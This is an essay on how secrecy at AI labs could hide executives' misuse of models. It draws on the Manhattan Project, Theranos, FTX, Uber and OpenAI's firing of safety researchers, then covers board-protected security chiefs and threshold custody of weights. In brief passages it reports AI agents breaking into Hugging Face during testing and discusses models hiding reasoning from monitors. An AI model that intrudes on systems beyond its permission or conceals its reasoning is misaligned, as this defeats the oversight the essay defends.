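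Six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project that explained a good deal of the physics. Even physicists who had worked on the bomb first learned from it what other laboratories had done. The Army still controlled the weapons and the factories and remained the main source of information about them. According to *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023), Groves used that position to mislead Congress and the public about radiation sickness, at first out of ignorance and later deliberately.

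The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians at the start of 1947. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The seven wartime leaders had learned about the bomb when Stimson needed their votes, but the committee's members had a legal right to know about the programme whether or not anyone needed their support. They could also compare what the commission, the military and the scientists told them.

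Although the act spread control of atomic weapons among more people, it made the secrecy around atomic knowledge broader and stricter than before. It created a category, "restricted data", that covered all information about making or using atomic weapons and producing the material for them, no matter who had worked it out or where. Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States or to help another country could be imprisoned for life or executed.

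The new system had its first major test after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, pressed hard for the programme, and Truman agreed to it in January 1950. The public had little say. The president did hear arguments from people who did not all work for the same person, but this didn't make him more cautious. Overseers can give a leader more choices and expose deception, but they may favour the dangerous option even more strongly than the leader does.

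### How far the analogy goes

Those who compare AI labs with the Manhattan Project draw opposite lessons. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, likens AI leaders' fear of being shut down to the Manhattan Project leaders' fear of Congress. *Situational Awareness* stresses the danger from outside and asks readers to imagine the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. It recalls that physicists knew Szilard in 1939 and 1940 as the leading advocate of secrecy about fission, and that most of them rebuffed him at first. Szilard had wanted scientists to keep their results from Germany, but five years later the Army's secrecy also kept their opinions from the president, and Szilard could not get a petition past Groves.

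Model weights need more protection than the bomb's design did, because a stolen copy is more like a duplicate of a finished bomb. Soviet spies stole knowledge, and the Soviet Union still needed four years, enormous factories and, by an estimate Wellerstein cites, about 600,000 people to turn it into a weapon. Stolen training methods are more like the knowledge Fuchs passed on.

Kokotajlo's fear of domestic secrecy fits the wartime record well, at least up to April 1945. But Groves answered to Stimson, and Stimson to an elected president, though that president may have been told little. At a private lab, the chain of command ends with a chief executive and a board. However, no lab is protected by wartime censorship. In June 1943 the government asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, and nearly all complied. A company's employees can resign, join a competitor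 and talk to reporters, though they may risk a lawsuit.

The bomb was also harder to hide than a model would be. The project employed 120,000 people, and Patterson complained that members of Congress kept hearing about it from their constituents. A model that does most of a lab's research needs a large data centre, which neighbours will notice, but they can't tell from the building what the model is working on. Using the bomb also made its existence public. Truman announced it within hours of Hiroshima, and investigators and historians could then begin asking who had decided what. A chief executive could use a model against his opponents for months without anyone outside the lab learning that there had been a decision to investigate.

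## Companies whose secrecy hid wrongdoing by executives

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a California blood-testing company, in 2003. She told investors that the company could run almost any laboratory test on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Its own machine, the Edison, never ran more than twelve kinds of test on patients and often failed its quality checks. Theranos ran most tests on other manufacturers' analysers. Holmes kept this from investors and from Walgreens, the pharmacy chain where Theranos took patients' blood. In court, she said she had been protecting a trade secret.

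### The trade secret at Theranos

John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, describes in his 2018 book *Bad Blood* how Holmes discouraged engineers and chemists from talking to each other. The two groups reported to her separately, so only she had the full picture. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and the company kept the Edisons in a separate laboratory called Normandy.

Holmes did have something to protect, because Theranos had altered some of the analysers to handle very small samples. According to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021), she testified that lawyers had advised the company to keep this confidential because manufacturers such as Siemens could steal the idea. Courthouse News quotes her as saying "we believed we would be put out of business if people found out". That fear is believable for a small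 company, but it only explains why she hid the alterations from Siemens. She could have told Walgreens under a confidentiality agreement, or admitted using other companies' machines without explaining how Theranos had changed them.

Her explanation also doesn't cover the machines that Theranos left unaltered, because Siemens could have learned nothing useful from hearing that Theranos used its ordinary machines. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that the unaltered machines did the vast majority of the patient testing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023).

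Holmes did more than withhold information. In 2014, she told a Fortune reporter that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies. The appeals court opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026) describes demonstrations at which investors and other guests believed a Theranos device was testing their blood. The device was instead running a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other machines.

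Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes claps back against serious allegations about Theranos* reports Holmes's testimony that Theranos told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, when it moved testing to a central laboratory, but did not tell Walgreens or anyone else. A former Walgreens official disputed this, saying the two companies had agreed on the change.

### What the inspectors saw

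Before regulators inspected Theranos's laboratory in December 2013, chief executive Elizabeth Holmes sent an email about the inspectors' path through the building and how to "avoid areas that cannot be accessed". An employee replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. Adam Rosendorff, then the laboratory's director, testified that nobody could enter or leave Normandy, the room that held Theranos's own testing devices, on inspection days. When Holmes's lawyer suggested that the aim was to protect trade secrets, Rosendorff asked who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board.

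Prosecutors say that the route took the inspectors only past other manufacturers' machines, and that Holmes deceived them. Rosendorff's evidence is more mixed, because he also agreed, according to Mountain View Voice, that he had been "always transparent" with the inspectors and would have shown them Normandy if they had asked. The inspectors found only minor deficiencies. Theranos may have got through the inspection without anyone telling a direct lie, because the inspectors did not ask to see Normandy.

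Theranos also kept the Edison out of a second check. Laboratories have to take part in proficiency testing, a neutral check of whether their results are accurate. Mark Pandori, a later laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these tests on other manufacturers' devices while it tested patients' blood on its own devices. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed a lot. An AI lab could similarly give an outside evaluator the model it sells while its leaders use a more capable one.

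In August and September 2015, the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos without warning, so this time the company could not plan the inspectors' route. CMS found that the laboratory had kept reporting patients' results after failed quality checks, and that its deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to Fortune (2016), within six months 81 patients had received results from blood tests that lacked adequate quality control.

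CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report in January 2016 but at first released only a short letter to the public. According to KQED's *How Theranos Put Patients in Immediate Jeopardy*, the agency would not release the detailed findings until it had approved the company's plan of correction. For a while, the regulator's own rules kept patients from learning what was wrong.

Dark Daily (2016) reports that CMS rejected the company's corrections that March. A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the Edison's records and concluded that every result it had reported might have affected a patient. Theranos voided all of those results. In July, CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes for two years from owning or running a laboratory.

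### Two junior employees

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from college. A month later, she warned colleagues that an Edison, one of the company's blood-testing machines, kept failing its quality checks for vitamin D, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Theranos limited what its teams knew about each other's work, but Cheung could still notice the problem because anyone who ran the machine could see it fail.

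Tyler Shultz, another young employee, emailed similar concerns to Holmes in April 2014. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board. Tyler and Cheung, who both worked with the machines, described the problems to him over dinner at his house. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), Cheung said she told him, "What they're telling you is not actually what's going on internally." George Shultz continued to trust Holmes over the two employees.

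Both left the company and later talked to Carreyrou, then at the Wall Street Journal. By May 2015, Theranos's president, Ramesh Balwani, had worked out that Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff were probably the sources. Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening lawsuits. The Journal later reported that Shultz's family had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Holmes conceded at her trial that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

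Despite the threats, Cheung wrote to CMS with her complaints in September 2015, shortly before its inspectors arrived, and the Journal published Carreyrou's first article on 15 October. Theranos had been testing patients throughout the almost two years since Cheung's first warning. Holmes then said on television that every test the company offered could run on its own device, though the company had stopped using the device altogether by July.

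Holmes and Balwani had separate trials. Her jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on the counts involving patients, and could not agree on three others. Balwani's jury convicted him on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. In 2025 the appeals court upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million. The charges concerned investors and patients, so neither jury decided whether steering the inspectors in 2013 was a crime.

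### Wirecard's auditors and FTX's code

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to have in the Philippines. Wirecard attributed much of its reported profit to business that outside partners handled for it, mostly in Asia and the Middle East, and said that a trustee held the proceeds. For years, EY accepted documents from the trustee and Wirecard as evidence of the money instead of taking the obvious step of asking the bank.

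In late 2019, after the Financial Times questioned its business, Wirecard hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018, because Wirecard and its partners had not supplied enough evidence. EY then pressed the two Philippine banks named in the paperwork for confirmation, and they said the documents were false. The auditors could probably have discovered much earlier that the money was missing if they had insisted on evidence that did not come through the company. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in 2022 and has denied wrongdoing.

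FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, told customers that its software automatically sold the positions of any trader who had borrowed and was losing too much. The rule did not apply to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. Unlock Blockchain, relaying a Reuters report, says FTX's chief engineer, Nishad Singh, wrote the exemption into the code in mid-2020 with the comment "Be extra careful not to liquidate". American regulators alleged that other changes gave Alameda almost unlimited credit and let it run a negative balance, which DL News says no other customer could do.

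The CFTC (2022), the US derivatives regulator, alleged in a court complaint that Alameda used customers' deposits for its own purposes, unknown to "all but a small circle of insiders". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and called the evidence "robust", according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

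FTX's software exempted Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, from rules that applied to other customers, so reading the published rules would have falsely reassured a customer. AI labs also control access to their models with software, and a lab could log every other employee's requests while a line of code exempts the chief executive's account. The written policy might be excellent and not reveal the exemption, so an outside assessor would have to read the code that enforces the policy or test it with that account.

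### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality can also restrain criticism when there is no fraud to hide. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against developing AGI in secret, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

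OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees who had already signed the clause, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

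OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality agreements already forbade former staff to reveal its technical secrets, so the non-disparagement clause added no protection against competitors or spies. It only kept people who knew the company well from criticizing its conduct. Many companies use such clauses, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI's concealed fraud.

### Who usually finds fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem. In roughly a third of the cases, it came to light through the company's own governance, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. They then sorted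 the other 152 cases by who had exposed them.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | What a secretive, privately owned lab could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Sight of other teams' work, and freedom to talk about their own |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Publicly traded shares |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Detailed published accounts |
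| Journalists | 13% | Sources willing to talk |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Access to the systems that matter |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Original evidence |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission, shareholders and lawyers | 13% | Most of the filings they rely on |

No single group found even a fifth of the frauds, so a company that loses one kind of watcher usually has others, but secrecy can remove several at once. A company with no publicly traded shares has no short sellers and few analysts, who together exposed 28% of the cases. That leaves more of the detection to employees, regulators, journalists and auditors, and a need-to-know rule can make fraud harder for all of them to find.

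Employees can easily discover fraud during their normal work, but reporting it can badly damage their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Rewards seem to help. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report false claims on government money can receive a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Legal protection for whistleblowers introduced in 2002 had no detectable effect. Dyck and colleagues therefore recommend extending the rewards to other corporate fraud. But a lab's leaders could misuse a model without taking any money from the government, so a reward based on recovered money might be worth nothing to the person who reports them.

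People with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to the biggest cases, which counts against the idea that such access is decisive. Journalists did especially well in the biggest cases and accounted for 24% of the weighted total. Perhaps large frauds attract enough attention for outsiders to uncover them without inside information. Inside knowledge probably matters more at a lab than it did in this sample, because an accounting fraud leaves false numbers in published accounts, while a chief executive who asks a model how to discredit a senator may leave no public trace.

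### Separating protective from self-serving secrecy

Theranos, Wirecard and FTX are famous because they were caught, and a list of scandals leaves out the many secretive companies that are honest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales acknowledge a related problem with their study of 216 cases, which includes no fraud that stayed hidden and none that a board stopped early. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), they used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. The firm's former clients came under closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds already under way. They estimate that normally only about a third of frauds come to light, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year. They use the word "fraud" loosely, to include alleged misconduct.

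Suppose that this 10% fraud rate applies to 1,000 companies, and that 90% of the fraudulent companies are very secretive, but so are 50% of the honest ones. Then 90 fraudulent companies and 450 honest ones would be very secretive, so a very secretive company would have a 17% chance of being fraudulent, which isn't much higher than average. Now suppose that 40% of the fraudulent companies steer inspectors away from important evidence, but only 2% of the honest ones do. Of the 58 companies that do this, 40 would be fraudulent, or 69%. Only the 10% comes from data, and the other percentages are assumptions. But a useful warning sign has to be something that honest companies seldom do, and keeping secrets from competitors is too common among them to be one.

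A better sign is whether the company also keeps the information from its board and regulator. Neither competes with the company, and both can promise confidentiality, so a company worried only about theft can usually share the information with them. They also need access that doesn't depend on the chief executive choosing what to show them. Wirecard's auditors received plenty of documents and Theranos's inspectors got a tour, but the companies chose what they saw. Secrecy toward a board or regulator does not prove fraud. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from most of Congress, and a lab might reasonably keep its training methods from a regulator with poor computer security, though it would have much less reason to hide which models its executives use.

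Secrecy is also easier to justify when the information would be useful to a thief. Details of how Theranos altered some of its analysers might have been valuable to Siemens, but the fact that it used others unaltered was not. Similarly, a lab can more easily justify hiding a new training method from most of its staff than hiding an executive's exemption from the access rules.

These tests come from a handful of known cases, and nobody has checked how often honest companies would fail them. The most ambiguous test is whether secrecy grows when people ask questions. Holmes threatened her former employees once a reporter started calling, and Wirecard sued the Financial Times. But honest companies also tighten their rules after a scare, as OpenAI reportedly did after DeepSeek released its rival model. The board should therefore look at whether the new restriction fits the danger. Limiting who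 can read a lab's code makes sense after hackers get into it. But if an employee asks why an executive's requests are missing from the usage logs, and the lab responds by closing the logs to employees, the board should find out what was in the logs.

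## Whom a lab's security team answers to

A lab's board would have to ask the security team to find out what was in the usage logs. That team usually also controls the keys that unlock the weights, and it can search work laptops and question staff. It is therefore the group in the company best placed to catch an executive who misuses a model, or to find the employee who complained about him. This is why it matters a lot who can hire and fire the team's chief and who reads the chief's reports.

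### Three firings at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff called three of the company's safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. Most of the detail comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked with people from several labs on a paper about reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can show that the model is planning something it shouldn't. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would have models reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies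 not to adopt these designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI Slack channel and then worked on a similar proposal. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending it to him.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate, and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

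On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI started looking for the source. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him. They found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

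OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. It first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They also denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings.

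Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year ago, but it never did. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she told the executive within minutes. They also deny being the source for The Information, as does Greenblatt.

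OpenAI's early statement accused the three of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so its complaint against her must concern something else, and OpenAI hasn't said what. The letter also mentions a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believe the rumour is based on a mistake.

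Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right. A lab has good reason to worry when staff discuss a sensitive investigation in disappearing messages, because it can't check afterwards what they said. The researchers can't produce those messages in their own defence either. If OpenAI wanted to punish people for airing safety concerns, it also had many others to choose from, since by the researchers' own count 394 employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development. In the researchers' favour, Korbak and Balesni had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry during the inquiry itself. OpenAI has not made public which information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke.

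The procedure looks bad even if OpenAI was right about the facts. Two of the three had been pressing for outsiders to see more. OpenAI wanted to limit what outsiders saw, and its own team was judging the pair's contacts with them. OpenAI called its investigation thorough, but its statement did not mention any review by directors or outside lawyers, though there may have been one.

The law would probably not have helped the three much. California's SB 53 protects lab employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate it, but not when they report it to an outside researcher.

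On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three fired employees had shared and why this justified firing them (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Such fear would also weaken the outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November, especially since the company can often choose which staff the assessors speak to (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

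OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had complained to directors that the company's security was too weak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his defence that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Evidently, an employee can be fired as a security risk even if he wants much stricter security than management does.

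### A chief who hid a breach and one who reported his employer

In November 2016, hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an older breach at the company. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report bugs, and had them falsely state in signed agreements that they had taken no data. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, but the lawyers handling the commission's inquiry did not know about the breach.

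When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan gave him a misleading summary. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. The judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Sullivan could hide the breach because his own team investigated it and kept the record. He reported to the chief executive, Kalanick, but this was no safeguard because Kalanick was willing to go along with hiding it. Giving Sullivan more independence wouldn't have solved the problem, since he also deceived the next chief executive. Uber had nobody outside the security team who regularly read the team's case files.

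Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became Twitter's head of security in 2020, alleged that about half of the staff could get into sensitive systems, and that executives had told him to give the board selected data that overstated the company's progress. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022, soon after Zatko began preparing a corrected account. That July, Zatko took his complaints to the Justice Department and two regulators. Twitter said that it had dismissed him for poor leadership and that his claims were full of inaccuracies.

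Twitter's board had a risk committee that was supposed to hear about such problems, but if Zatko's account is true, it heard only what management allowed him to say. A formal reporting line from the security chief to the board does little if the chief executive can fire the security chief and edit their reports.

### Four working models of independence

Other industries have had to protect internal critics from their bosses, and four of their arrangements could be adapted to a lab.

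Internal auditors check a company's controls on behalf of its board. Their professional standards give the chief auditor a direct line to the board, normally through a committee of directors, and unrestricted access to records and staff. The chief auditor may still report to the chief executive on administrative matters such as expenses.

New York State's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Each year the firm must also tell the regulator whether it complied with the rules, in a statement signed by that officer and the firm's highest-ranking executive.

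Federal rules require quality assurance staff at American nuclear plants to have enough "independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. Inspectors may not check their own work. The operator also needs the regulator's approval before it weakens its quality assurance programme, so an executive cannot bypass the inspectors by quietly rewriting their instructions.

The remaining model comes from defence contractors with foreign owners, such as the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems. To handle classified work, such a company may have to set up a permanent board committee called a government security committee. Its members are American directors with no previous ties to the owner, together with directors and officers who hold security clearances. Directors who represent the owner can't join.

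| Model | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who receives reports | What the overseers can halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Management, with the board's approval | Management, with the board's approval | The board or its audit committee | Nothing |
| New York's security chiefs | The firm | The firm | The board; the regulator gets the signed annual statement | Very little, though exceptions to some login and encryption rules need the chief's written approval |
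| Nuclear quality assurance | The plant's operator | The operator, but not for raising a safety concern | Managers senior enough to protect its independence; the regulator can inspect its records | Work at marked inspection points, until an inspector consents |
| Government security committee | The owner, with the Pentagon's approval of the outside directors | The owner, with the Pentagon's approval | The Pentagon, at least once a year | Visits by the owner's staff, and their access to protected information |

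Suppose a lab's chief executive orders the security team to delete a month of his own usage logs. An internal auditor who found out could tell the audit committee, but the logs might be gone before it met. New York's rule would offer less protection than it seems to, because it lets the security chief report urgent problems to senior officers, who include the chief executive, instead of to the board. Her strongest option would be to refuse to sign the annual statement months later. Under the nuclear rule, the lab could require an inspector's agreement before any log is deleted. A government security committee could object and inform the Pentagon, and the chief executive could not replace its outside directors without the Pentagon's consent.

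Of these models, the government security committee is the closest match for insider capture because only it is designed for the possibility that the owners themselves are the threat. But it depends on a trustworthy government and would be useless if officials and executives were working together. The nuclear model is the best at stopping something before it happens, but it can still fail badly. It applied at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid before anyone discovered it in 2002. A lab could combine the nuclear rule's stopping points with the auditor's line to the board without having to share secrets with many people.

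### How the labs compare

OpenAI's chief information security officer is Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. According to The Indian Express, Reuters found that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. It is unclear how he and Stuckey divide the work. Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security, which a security chief without engineers of his own could hardly have done. But a product executive's main job is to ship products, which an open investigation or a locked system can delay.

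OpenAI has already faced that conflict. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued its tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the accounts are accurate, the employees needed the power that a nuclear inspector has to stop work even when it is behind schedule.

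OpenAI gives some staff the power to stop its agents. When an automated alert goes off, security engineers and researchers investigate, and they pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to The Next Web (2026). This rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default. But it concerns agents that misbehave, and an agent that follows the chief executive's instructions to research a senator might not set off any alert.

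Since 2024, OpenAI has also said that a committee of its board can delay a model's release over safety concerns, but an executive could misuse a model without releasing it. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" who oversees its safety policy, and its 2024 policy let employees report breaches to that officer anonymously. In October 2024, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He may do the job well, but an employee with a complaint about the founders would be sending it to one of them. The labs have generally published much more about who decides on releases than about who can dismiss their heads of security. Who holds that power would matter even more under the SL5 draft, which lets a lab's own chief security officer certify its buildings.

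SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring large labs to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The lab still runs the process itself, but it must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director or officer whom the report accuses.

All of these arrangements depend on a board strong enough to uphold them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He soon returned as chief executive and rejoined the board the following March, after a law firm's review that reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. A security chief at OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the board would prevail if it challenged him again.

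### The case against an independent chief

Many engineers would say that a security chief who answers only to the board would slow the lab down without making it safer. Security involves hundreds of small decisions a day, and someone whom management can't overrule has little reason to accept a risk to help a team meet a deadline. Engineers who see the chief as the board's informer may stop reporting their own mistakes. The chief might also miss the meetings where executives make plans, and hear about a new system only after it is running.

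These are serious drawbacks, but most of them come from making the chief independent in everything. A chief can answer to management on ordinary matters such as passwords and laptops, and need the board's protection only on a few others: the chief's own dismissal, investigations of executives, changes to the logs, and exemptions from the access rules. Those come up rarely, so a delay of a day or two would do little harm. Internal auditors already answer to both management and the board in this way.

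The greater danger is that the security chief gains power of his own. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, kept files on politicians, and stayed in office under presidents who might have liked to replace him. A lab's security chief could collect similar material on executives and directors and use a very capable model to search it. A security chief can also keep secrets from an honest boss, as Sullivan did when he deceived Khosrowshahi.

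Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term, and a lab could likewise appoint its security chief for a fixed term. It could also let the chief stop a use of the model but not start one, and have internal auditors review the security team's case files and searches. An abusive chief could still obstruct the lab's work and annoy people, but would find it much harder to use the model or the files for his own ends.

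The same auditors, or a director, should see the evidence before a lab fires anyone whose job is to talk to outside assessors. This review might take a week, and the lab could suspend the person's access in the meantime. It would not expose secrets, because directors and auditors can keep them. In the OpenAI case, it would have given the remaining staff some assurance from someone who did not work for management, whether or not the three had broken the rules.

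## Splitting control of model weights among several parties

A security chief protected by the board can refuse to copy a model's weights for the chief executive, but the executive may then find an engineer who will. The lab could make that engineer's help useless by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people. Under this arrangement, called threshold custody, unlocking the weights requires any *k* of the *n* key holders. The SL5 draft's dual authorization is a minimal version in which the company chooses both approvers. With more holders, some of them outsiders, the lab could still unlock the weights if a few were absent, and perhaps keep them secure if one or two were bribed. It would not have to hide anything more from its staff, because threshold custody limits only what people can do.

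### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Giving each person some of a key's digits is a poor way to share control of it. If five people each hold eight digits of a 40-digit key, all five are needed every time the key is used, and any four can find the missing digits by trying every combination. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It works because three points determine a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², while two points leave many such curves possible.

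Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The lab picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The key is the value of f at x = 0, and each holder gets the value at a different nonzero point. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

| Holder (x) | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder after division by 11) |
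|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 |

Holder 4's share happens to equal the key, but she has no way of knowing that.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by taking three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. The x terms cancel (3 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 0), and so do the x² terms (3 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 9 = 0), which leaves only the key. The sum is 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Any other group of three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

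Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire, knowing only the values 1 and 10. The formula 8x + 4x² fits both values if the key is 0, and 4 + 2x + 6x² fits them if the key is 4. Exactly one formula fits for each of the 11 possible keys, and the lab was equally likely to have picked any of them. The conspirators therefore still have a one in 11 chance of guessing the key, and a faster computer would not improve it. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, so guessing it is not feasible. The weights stay in one large encrypted file, and each holder only has to protect a short number.

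Whoever picks the formula knows the key, so a sealed device should pick it while the holders watch. Holders who leave may keep a copy of their share, so the lab can change the shares by adding a second random formula whose value at zero is zero, such as 4x + x². The five shares become 6, 0, 0, 6 and 7. The first three still give the key, since 3 × 6 − 3 × 0 + 0 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gets 3 instead of 7. Any three old shares would still give the key, so the lab should refresh the shares before three have leaked.

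### Corrupt holders and missing holders

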